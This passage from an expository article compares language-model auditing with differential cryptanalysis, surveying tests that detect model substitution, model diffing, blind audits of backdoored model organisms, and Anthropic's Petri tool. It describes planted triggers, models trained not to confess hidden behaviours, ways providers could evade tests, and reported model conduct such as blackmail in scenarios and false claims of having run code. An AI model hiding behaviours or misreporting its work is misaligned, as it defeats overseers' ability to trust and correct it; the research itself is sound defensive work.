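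They also measured false alarms when the provider used an ordinary system prompt, and compared their audit with two others:

| System prompt | Paired questions | Comparison with a trusted local model | Comparison with past answer lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 5.05% | 0.05% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 1.83% | 36.96% | 26.29% |
| A short safety instruction | 0.73% | 34.98% | 25.72% |

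The paired audit did better because a system prompt affects both answers in a pair, and the effects largely cancel. The key cancels in a similar way in a differential attack, though there the cancellation is exact. For Qwen3-32B with the "helpful assistant" prompt, the false-alarm rate was 7.30 per cent. Asking 50 questions instead of 20 raised the average detection rate to 94.4 per cent, while false alarms without a system prompt rose only to 0.35 per cent.

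The audit raised an alarm for 7 of 15 live services that offered OpenAI models. Chen and colleagues don't accuse these providers of anything, because they couldn't check what the services were doing. All seven services advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, and six had a total of exactly 3, while all four that advertised GPT-4o mini scored 0. The alarms may have occurred because the newer models respond less to the probe, which Chen and colleagues had calibrated on different models.

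### Choosing what to change

Auditors of language models can borrow the cryptanalyst's practice of changing one part of an input and holding the rest fixed, as long as they use repeated samples and control pairs. But the theory of how a difference travels through a cipher doesn't apply to language models, so a black-box auditor can't calculate in advance which words to change. Suppose a model steers users towards one company depending on the city they mention in a question about banks. Swapping York for Leeds would expose the steering, but swapping the user's name or job would not, however many samples the auditor took.

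*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest what to change. The model reads thirty examples of a task, such as loan applications, and proposes features that might influence a decision. The method then produces two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The test uses only the pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. If the feature has no effect, the version with it should get the better decision in about half of those pairs.

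They tried this on seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. Besides known biases such as gender and race, they found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that the models rarely mentioned in their reasoning. Most effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. That result took 5,000 queries, two versions each of 2,500 applications, which is more than the auditor's three thousand. Stopping early when the result was clear, or when a feature looked unlikely to show an effect, saved about a third of the queries.

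The suggestions are based on what might plausibly affect a decision, not on the audited model's behavior. This works for biases that people or other models can imagine, but a planted trigger could be an arbitrary phrase that nobody would think to test. Chen and colleagues had a better basis for choosing their probe, because they knew what kind of manipulation they were looking for and had studied its effects on models they could inspect.

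## Statistical tests on live model services

An auditor who doesn't know which part of a prompt to change can still check whether a service answers as the advertised model would. Many companies sell access to the same published models, and their customers see only the output text. A provider can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by running a cheaper model under the advertised name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5, although its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

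Tests for such substitutions are the closest thing auditors have to a cryptanalyst's distinguisher. They compare the service with a trusted copy of the model, though the auditor usually has to estimate both output distributions from samples.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a two-sample test. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects answers from a reference model and from the service. If P(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the service, the two hypotheses are:

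- H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the set and every answer
- H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt and answer

The test estimates how far apart P and Q are with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a single prompt,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are two answers from the reference, z and z′ are two answers from the service, k is a measure of how similar two answers are, and E stands for the average. The formula adds the typical similarity within each source and subtracts twice the similarity between them. If the sources are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. To decide whether an estimate is too large to be chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups, as in Rauba and colleagues' test.

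The auditor still has to choose k. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. "London is large" and "London is old" agree in two places out of three, so even a few answers provide some information. Counting two answers as similar only if they are identical would detect any difference between P and Q with enough samples. But a language model rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice, and if no answer appears more than once in the whole collection, every similarity is zero and the test cannot detect a difference.

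This choice can miss real differences between sources. Suppose one source always writes AA or BB, with equal probability, and another always writes AB or BA, also with equal probability. They never give the same answer, but each writes A half the time in each position. Two answers agree in one position on average, whether they come from the same source or different ones, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Exact matching would reveal the difference after a few samples. Like the XOR of a few ciphertext bits, the count of matching positions can detect a difference only if the difference affects it.

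In practice, the test usually seems to detect altered models. Gao and colleagues tried it on five open models, asking each to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 each from the service and the reference model, the median power was 77.4 per cent across several kinds of alteration, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Power was much lower when the only difference was that the service used 16-bit numbers and the reference used 32-bit ones. Many users wouldn't mind missing that change, since 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision.

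Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published model. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and says the company did not see the research before its release.

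### Asking each question only once

A provider that notices someone asking the same question ten times might send those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and send each one only once.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the service and generates 100 more on their own computers with a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then uses the copy to score all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, the copy ranks the possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. Less predictable answers get higher scores.

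If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers, its percentile is 0.73. An honest service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model might produce too many percentiles near one end. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles are from an even spread, and the auditor raises an alarm if a distance at least that large would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

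Zhu and colleagues compared this with Gao and colleagues' test, allowing each 100 queries to the service. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantized model, from none to all, and averaged the power over that range:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
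| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

A test that raised alarms at random 5 per cent of the time would score 5 per cent, so neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit models. Hidden system prompts were much easier to detect. The rank-based test averaged between 85.8 and 89.5 per cent when the provider added one designed to remove the model's safety restrictions.

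Tests on live services revealed another weakness of comparing strings. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank-based test flagged it 18.8 per cent of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test flagged it 21.1 per cent of the time.

The rank-based test requires a copy of the model that the auditor can run, so it cannot be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT. Zhu and colleagues also did not try it against a provider who knows how the test works.

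### Examining prompts one at a time

These tests fix the number of queries in advance. An auditor who instead checks the result after every few queries, and stops once it looks significant, will raise too many false alarms, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows such checks. It belongs to the same family as the sequential distinguishers that Junod studied.

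The auditor chooses a behaviour to measure, such as toxicity, and a program that scores it from 0 to 1. Each prompt goes to both the original model and the current one. An imaginary gambler then bets that the two models' scores differ, starting with a wealth of 1. After each prompt,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the scores of the original and the current model's answers, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to tell the two apart. The auditor sets the tolerance ε, which is 0 if no change is acceptable. If φ(b) is 0.3 and φ(b′) is 0.1, for example, the wealth grows by 20 per cent, and seventeen such rounds in a row would take it past 20.

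If the behaviour hasn't changed, no betting strategy can make a profit on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, however often they check the wealth and whenever they stop. If the behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance, the test will eventually detect it, provided the network learns well enough.

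Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. In another experiment, they set the tolerance to the amount Llama's translations changed when worked examples were added to the prompt. The test then detected a switch to a better translation model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

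This comes closer to detecting harm than comparing strings does, because an alarm means that a particular behaviour has changed. But the auditor has to know which behaviour to measure and how to score it. As Richter and colleagues point out, that is still an open problem for behaviours such as deception.

### Honest services differ too

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much weaker results from the MMD test than Gao and colleagues, who had reported good power against everything except 16-bit rounding. On smaller models, its power against 8-bit versions was always below 20 per cent and usually close to 5, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. On larger models, it did better only if the provider substituted most of the answers. When 20 per cent came from the 8-bit version, the power fell to about 5 per cent, no better than chance. Zhu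 and colleagues' 8-bit results, on different models, are closer to Cai and colleagues' than to Gao and colleagues'.

Other simple checks did no better against quantization. Classifiers trained to distinguish quantized models' answers from those of the original models were right about half the time. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a standard benchmark, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it give a false name.

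Cai and colleagues also found that differences in the software used to run a model can cause false alarms. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token. Across 100 questions, the services' answers still never exactly matched those from a local copy. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that may be enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ.

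Providers also make legitimate choices that affect the answers, such as the default temperature, a standard system prompt or a penalty for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes comparing a service with a range of acceptable set-ups instead of a single reference, which makes a test less likely to raise an alarm. Adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank-based test had no power to detect a provider substituting 10 per cent of answers when the thresholds allowed for 16 to 19 set-ups and the budget was 200 requests. The adapted MMD test used only two answers per prompt, but a separate check with ten gave the same result.

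*API-TAIL*'s own test relies on a difference between honest providers, whose settings tend to shift all their answers in the same direction, and substitute models, which produce individual answers that don't fit. The auditor uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer is, then finds the temperature at which the scores balance out across the batch and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests and 10 per cent substitution, the test's power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 cases. It was zero in one case, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, served by its developer.

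### Sharing the random numbers

Differential cryptanalysis works because a cipher gives the same output every time it gets the same input under the same key. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) comes close to restoring this property in language models. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. An auditor who knows the seed can use the advertised model and the sampling settings to predict almost every token.

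The auditor feeds the service's answer into a trusted copy of the model and finds which token the copy would have chosen at each position with the same random numbers. For an honest provider, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match. Where a token doesn't match, the auditor measures how far it fell short of the copy's choice. A rounding difference can change the choice only if two tokens were nearly tied, so an honest provider's gaps should be small. Averaging the gaps over many tokens reveals small but persistent problems.

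Using DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output, about one long answer. Detecting a subtler change, storing some of the model's intermediate results with 8 bits, typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. They also tried to evade detection by adjusting the altered model's temperature until its answers were, on average, as surprising as the original's. This worked against a test that measured only how surprising the tokens were, but not against DiFR.

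The auditor needs the model's weights, the exact sampling procedure and the seed, so the provider has to cooperate. Without a seed, the auditor can send requests at temperature zero and replay those. For one of the three models, however, differences between two types of graphics processor hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Running that model with different software had an effect as large as the 8-bit change. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main analysis because they didn't want to treat such a large difference as normal, and anyone using the test has to make a similar decision about how much variation to accept from an honest provider.

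Cai and colleagues suggest relying on hardware instead. Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed environment and certify which model is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using the sealed environment reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 3 per cent. Certification would provide much stronger evidence than any test of the outputs, but only if providers adopt it.

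### Choosing sensitive inputs

The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues use fairly ordinary prompts. A cryptanalyst would instead look for inputs on which the two sources being compared differ most, as some recent tests do.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models pick some answers more often than others even when told to choose at random, and the most common picks vary from model to model. With so few possible answers, the auditor can count them and apply a chi-squared test, as Vaudenay did with DES. The test uses five prompts, with fifty answers to each from the suspect service and a stored set of a thousand from the developer's own service. Because it needs only these answers, it also works for closed models.

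Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and could tell the two models apart even when they came from the same family. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. That accuracy was measured on providers that replaced every answer. For some models, the test also flags small changes in settings and can't distinguish them from a substitution. A provider could also learn to recognise the test's five prompts.

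Tests can be even more sensitive if the service returns probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent only the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. Ten requests before a change and ten after were often enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training). At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a service every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. But only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities.

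In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the tokens it returns. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Nearly any change to the weights breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears. If the two tokens are equally likely, ten answers from an unchanged model have a 1 in 512 chance of all starting with the same token, so ten matching answers are strong evidence of a change.

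To find these prompts, the auditor sends many very short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. This method found at least one such prompt on more than 70 per cent of 131 commercial services. An attacker would need a similar experimental search against a cipher with a secret design, but here the search takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most services. The prompts are specific to a model, so the auditor has to repeat the search for each model.

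Chauvin and colleagues compared altered models with unaltered ones, using five such prompts and three answers to each. The altered model got the higher score 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The MMD test reached 61 per cent at the same cost, and reaching 88 per cent cost about thirty times as much. They also monitored 53 live services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an announcement by Together AI that it had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to an entirely different model.

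### Would these tests find a hidden behaviour?

Each of these tests needs a reference to compare the service with. If the reference model already has the hidden behaviour, an exact copy of it will pass. An auditor who buys answers from a developer's official service can use them to show that a reseller provides the same model, but not that the developer's model is safe.

A detectable difference between services also may not affect how well they perform. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of services with the gap in how many problems they solved. The two were only moderately related (R² = 0.39), and some pairs gave very different answers that were equally wrong.

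A rare trigger is even harder to detect. Three thousand random prompts, as in the earlier example, would miss a one-in-100,000 trigger about 97 per cent of the time. If the model is otherwise identical to the reference, any test based on those prompts can flag it at most about three percentage points more often than it would flag an honest model. *API-TAIL* looks for individual odd answers, but the lowest substitution rate it covers is 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the rate of this trigger. Richter and colleagues state that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, meaning behaviours that appear only in response to a specific trigger.

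Training a model to behave differently on one topic may also change its behaviour on others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia text, with a power of more than 50 per cent after just 42 training steps. Training a model to recommend one bank to people in York may likewise alter its answers to unrelated questions, if only slightly. An auditor who had tested the earlier version could then detect the change without mentioning York. But the test could give the same result if the developer had only improved the model's French.

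## Comparing a model with its earlier or modified versions

An auditor has to find out how two versions of a model behave differently, not just whether they do, to tell better French from secret steering. Researchers call this search model diffing, after the "diffs" that show programmers what changed between two versions of a file. They usually compare a model with a closely related one, such as the previous release or the base model it was fine-tuned from.

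The nearest idea in cryptanalysis is the related-key attack, in which the attacker queries one cipher under two secret keys with a known relation. A fine-tuned model and its base model usually have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, much as the two encryptions differ only in the key. In both cases, comparing outputs helps remove whatever the two have in common. For example, if both versions of a model overuse the same word, the fine-tuning probably isn't the reason.

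A related-key attacker knows how the keys are related and uses that to find them, whereas an auditor seldom knows how two versions of a model are related and is trying to find out. Even a developer who subtracts one set of weights from the other gets a very long list of small changes, with no way to calculate which prompts they will affect. The auditor has to look for those prompts by experiment.

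### Describing the differences in words

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automates the comparison people make when they notice that one chatbot is friendlier or more formal than another. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposes traits on which the two models differ. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair shows more of the trait. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie. The system drops traits on which the judges barely agree, then looks for new traits in the pairs it couldn't tell apart.

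Using ten such traits, a simple classifier could tell Llama 3 70B's answers from those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus about 80 per cent of the time. On maths problems that GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B had both solved correctly, the figure was 97 per cent, because the two models set out their working so differently.

Dunlap and colleagues also checked the system against an earlier study in which 200 people had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The system found most of the differences reported in that study but missed two. One was that ChatGPT may make up facts, which would matter more to an auditor than tone. Dunlap and colleagues add that the judges are often wrong and that a second run can produce different traits.

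Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) came closer to an audit in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* by comparing related models. They sent each pair of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how the two answers to each prompt differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model turned each group into a hypothesis about one of the models. A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

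One of the models was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method detected that this model gave harmful advice. The judge saw a difference of this kind on only 3.4 per cent of the prompts, or about 17 of the 500, and the fine-tuned model was the worse one every time. An auditor who compared thirty pairs of answers would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no example.

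The method missed the assumption that researchers had trained into a version of Gemma 2 9B, which was that the user is a woman. It found only that the model's answers were shorter, less detailed and occasionally garbled, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated its assumption in the answers they collected. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to do so, and even those rarely brought out the behaviour, so no analysis of the same answers could have done much better.

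Kempf and colleagues also tried a second method, in which another language model reads both sets of answers and a program records which of its internal features activate. This still needs only text from the models being compared. The results were about as accurate as those of the first method but tended to describe surface signs of a change. Between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the second method detected more vertical bars and hyphens, while the first detected more tables. Both were correct, because the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, a change Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues consider neither method well enough tested to serve as an audit by itself.

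### Agents that choose the prompts

A fixed set of prompts can reveal only the differences that those prompts bring out. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind instead built diffing agents, language models that choose their own prompts based on earlier answers. Each agent has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, test any apparent difference on new prompts, look for exceptions, and report no difference if the pattern doesn't hold.

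The team ran the agent on several pairs of Gemini models, with 50 starting prompts for each pair. The agent found, for instance, that in short stories about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the gender and the name. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to explain how to make a weapon, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. A standard evaluation would be unlikely to test for either difference. When the two models in a pair were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference.

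To test the agent on known differences, the team gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction that applied only when triggered. One instruction was to reply in French to prompts of fewer than thirty words. The agent reported that the model replied in French to English prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which is close enough to count as correct. The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. When the trigger was a spelling error, which none of the starting prompts contained, one run reported only that the models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently.

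The team also tested how much access to the second model helps. They planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10 per cent longer or a different indentation in Python code, and gave the same task to a nearly identical agent that could query only the altered model. The agent with both models did better for almost every combination of behaviour and trigger. In one test, the altered model used unusual indentation if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with one model reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby. The agent with both models noticed that one indented by two spaces and the other by four, although it missed the connection with animals.

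That habit may have been real, but the agent could not tell whether it was new. Similarly, indenting code by two spaces seems odd only if one knows that the original model used four. A reference model helps most with changes like this. When the planted behaviour was conspicuous, such as replying in French, agents without a reference model often noticed it too.

The diffing agent did no better than Kempf and colleagues with the version of Gemma that assumes its user is a woman. It found shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI. The team blames the model organism, whose training changed many things, some of them more noticeable than the intended change. That explanation is fair to the agent, whose reports held up in spot checks. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes many things at once, and an auditor would still have to find the harmful change among them.

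*Diff Mining* (2026) cites a contrasting complaint that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect and therefore make poor tests of auditing. Both complaints can be true, because side effects can make an alteration easy to detect while making its purpose harder to identify.

### Amplifying differences in probability

If an auditor can see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, a behaviour may be detectable before it ever appears in an answer. *Diff Mining* describes a technique that compares the scores two models give each word and exaggerates the difference while generating text. In its simplest form,

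new score = modified model's score + α × (modified model's score − reference model's score)

where the scores are logarithms of probabilities and α sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose the name of a certain bank has a probability of 0.1 per cent in the reference model and 1 per cent in the modified one. An auditor who samples the modified model would see the name about once in a hundred answers. If the other words keep their relative probabilities, setting α to 1 raises the name's probability to about 9 per cent, and setting it to 2 raises it to about 51 per cent.

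*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, applies this idea to the 56 model organisms of Sheshadri and colleagues. The paper calls its version adversarial decoding and describes it as black-box, but the method needs scores that a service returning only text doesn't provide. The method also works without the base model, using a reference prompted for safety instead.

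In the same paper, adversarial decoding performs as well as a second method that requires the weights of both models. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes this second method, which splits the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into components ordered by strength and keeps only the strongest one. The researchers hope that this component holds the planted behaviour and that the weaker ones hold the effects of later training not to disclose it. They then give the resulting model fifteen prompts asking it to disclose unusual traits.

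An investigator model that read the answers identified the behaviour in 85 to 98 per cent of attempts when the model organism had learned it from documents describing it, but in only 18 to 38 per cent when it had learned from example conversations. Before being trained not to confess, the first group had also confessed at a rate of 59 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the second. The method may therefore depend on the model's ability to describe its own behaviour, which a model with a real hidden flaw might lack. It also did poorly on a model with 52 planted biases, where the strongest component revealed none and the three strongest together revealed three.

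### Picking out the compromised model

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew which model had been altered. But in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained pairs of similar models, one of which had a hidden flaw, and a blue team had to identify the flawed model and explain what was wrong with it. The red team released hints along the way.

The first two rounds used image classifiers. In one, a small red triangle in the corner of a picture made the flawed model classify the picture as a truck. The blue team's best method changed each image slightly, in the direction that would most increase the model's error, and compared how the two models performed. This identified the flawed model 82 per cent of the time, and every time after the team got a hint to look at trucks. But the team needed the models' weights to calculate the changes, and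 never worked out that the trigger was a triangle.

The other four rounds used language models:

| Planted change | Hint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden system prompt containing a user's personal details | None needed | The model revealed its instructions |
| False cures for incurable diseases | The models write different stories about a girl with cancer | One model's patients nearly always recovered, but the team did not discover the false cures |
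| Promotion of Tide, a detergent brand | One model may influence consumers in certain contexts | The team found the promotion |
| Removal of knowledge about Harry Potter | One model doesn't know certain literature | The team found the missing books |

Only the first of these four rounds was black-box. The blue team solved it by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which many chat services don't allow. Because of a recording error, the team saved only the flawed model's answers, so its success is not evidence that comparing two models helped.

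In the next round, the blue team could tell at once which model was flawed, because the red team's method of fine-tuning had left extra components in the file. The red team avoided this mistake afterwards. For Harry Potter, the blue team measured the probability each model assigned to the titles of 1,000 popular books, and J. K. Rowling's name kept appearing among the least probable. The test was sensible, but nobody would have chosen it without the hint about literature.

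Some hints revealed more than others. The one about cancer stories came from a side effect that the red team had noticed and an attentive user might have noticed too, while the one about literature nearly gave the answer. Each of these rounds used only one pair of models, so the exercise can't provide a success rate. Still, the blue team had the weights in the last three rounds and learned little from most of its attempts to analyse them, whereas simple questions worked well once the team knew the subject. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the version presented at ICML in 2026, likewise concludes that effective audits of language models needed some hint about the behaviour.

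### Fine-tuning as a test

Two models may answer every test prompt the same way and still respond differently to further training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* uses this difference to look for behaviours whose trigger the auditor doesn't know. The auditor trains the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour but lets only a small random share of the adjustable weights, typically 3 to 25 per cent, change. A model that already has the behaviour in some narrow situation should need only a small adjustment to show it everywhere, while a model without it should need a larger one. Both models learn the behaviour if too many weights can change, and neither does if too few can.

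The researchers built five model organisms that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers, for example by failing to mention an obvious danger. They built five controls that behaved well throughout. They then collected a hundred answers to each of ten kinds of prompt designed to extract a confession, but these answers did not distinguish the model organisms from the controls. Fine-tuning 5 per cent of the weights distinguished the model organism from the control in all five pairs.

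To compare different behaviours in one model, they divide the score after fine-tuning only some of the adjustable weights by the score after fine-tuning all of them. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When 5 per cent of the weights could change, the ratio was 0.64 for examples of that behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. This is better evidence than another model organism would provide, because nobody had planted the false claims about code.

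The researchers also used AuditBench, after screening thirteen of its models against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models qualified, and limited fine-tuning separated all seven from the unmodified model.

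The screening was reasonable, because a model that hardly misbehaves even with the trigger is a poor test of whether a method can find the misbehaviour without the trigger. But the six models that failed it included those with a secret geopolitical loyalty and a tendency to promote themselves, behaviours that are subtle by design. The detection rate of seven out of seven therefore can't be expected to hold across AuditBench, and the study doesn't establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

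This requires much more than black-box access, because the auditor must be able to retrain the model and control which weights change. The researchers suggest that companies could adapt their fine-tuning services to allow it. The auditor also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, although examples on a related theme were enough for the AuditBench models. Even then, a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. The auditor makes the second version of the model and so knows how the two are related, like an attacker who chooses the difference between two keys. In this respect, the test resembles a related-key attack more closely than the other comparisons do.

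### Without a clean relative

Outside auditors often can't obtain an earlier version or a base model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using models from other companies instead. The auditor gives all the models the same prompts and looks for ways the audited model differs from the rest, without assuming that the others are unbiased or correct. This can show that a model is unusual but not that anything is wrong with it. It also loses much of the advantage of comparing related models. Unrelated models differ so much in style that Dunlap and colleagues could tell their answers apart using ten traits, and an auditor would have to find any secret steering among those harmless differences.

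Even with a suitable reference, the auditor may not be able to tell what caused a difference. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a conceptual paper about providers that secretly adjust a model's answers, suggests measuring how far a live service departs from a reference model on each prompt and checking whether the differences cluster around certain companies, regions or political topics. If the differences were largest for questions about banks in York, the auditor would know to investigate those answers. But the paper also argues that an auditor generally can't establish the cause from outputs unless the provider discloses more, such as probabilities or code.

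A related model that shares the flaw is a worse problem, because the auditor may not realise that it does. Suppose the preference for one bank came from the base model's training data. The base model and every version made from it might then recommend that bank to people in York, and even a perfect comparison would show no difference between them. Taking differences helps a differential attack by cancelling the unknown key, but here it cancels the behaviour the auditor wants to find.

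## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

An auditor with no clean model for comparison must question the suspect model directly, as most auditors already do. Blind tests on model organisms (models with a planted behaviour that the auditor doesn't know) show how well this works. Any method borrowed from cryptanalysis should improve on these results.

### From hand-built tests to automated auditors

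Red-teamers usually start with a suspicion, for example that a model would use blackmail to protect its goals. As Anthropic describes the process, they design a scenario where this could happen and create the emails, documents and software tools for it. They then run the model, read the transcripts, add up the results and revise the scenario. All this work tests one suspicion, and there are far more possible behaviours than people can check by hand.

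Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of these steps. The researcher writes a seed, a short instruction in ordinary language about what to investigate. An auditor model then makes a plan and talks to the audited model over several turns. It plays the user, makes up the results of any software tools the audited model tries to use, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, so that researchers can read the most worrying ones first.

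Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger version with 181 seeds, two auditor models and three judges, which produces 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each audited model. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could bring out a behaviour. A deception score of 0.05, for example, doesn't mean that a model deceives 5 per cent of its users. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. By then, Anthropic had used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

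Researchers can also use Petri for something like a paired experiment. In one set of scenarios, models working for a fictional company sometimes reported its wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that models did this less often when they had less freedom to act alone, or when the company's leaders were not involved. But according to *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, the auditor model normally invents new surroundings for each run. Two runs meant to differ in one feature therefore differ in many others, whereas an attacker using differential cryptanalysis changes only the intended bits.

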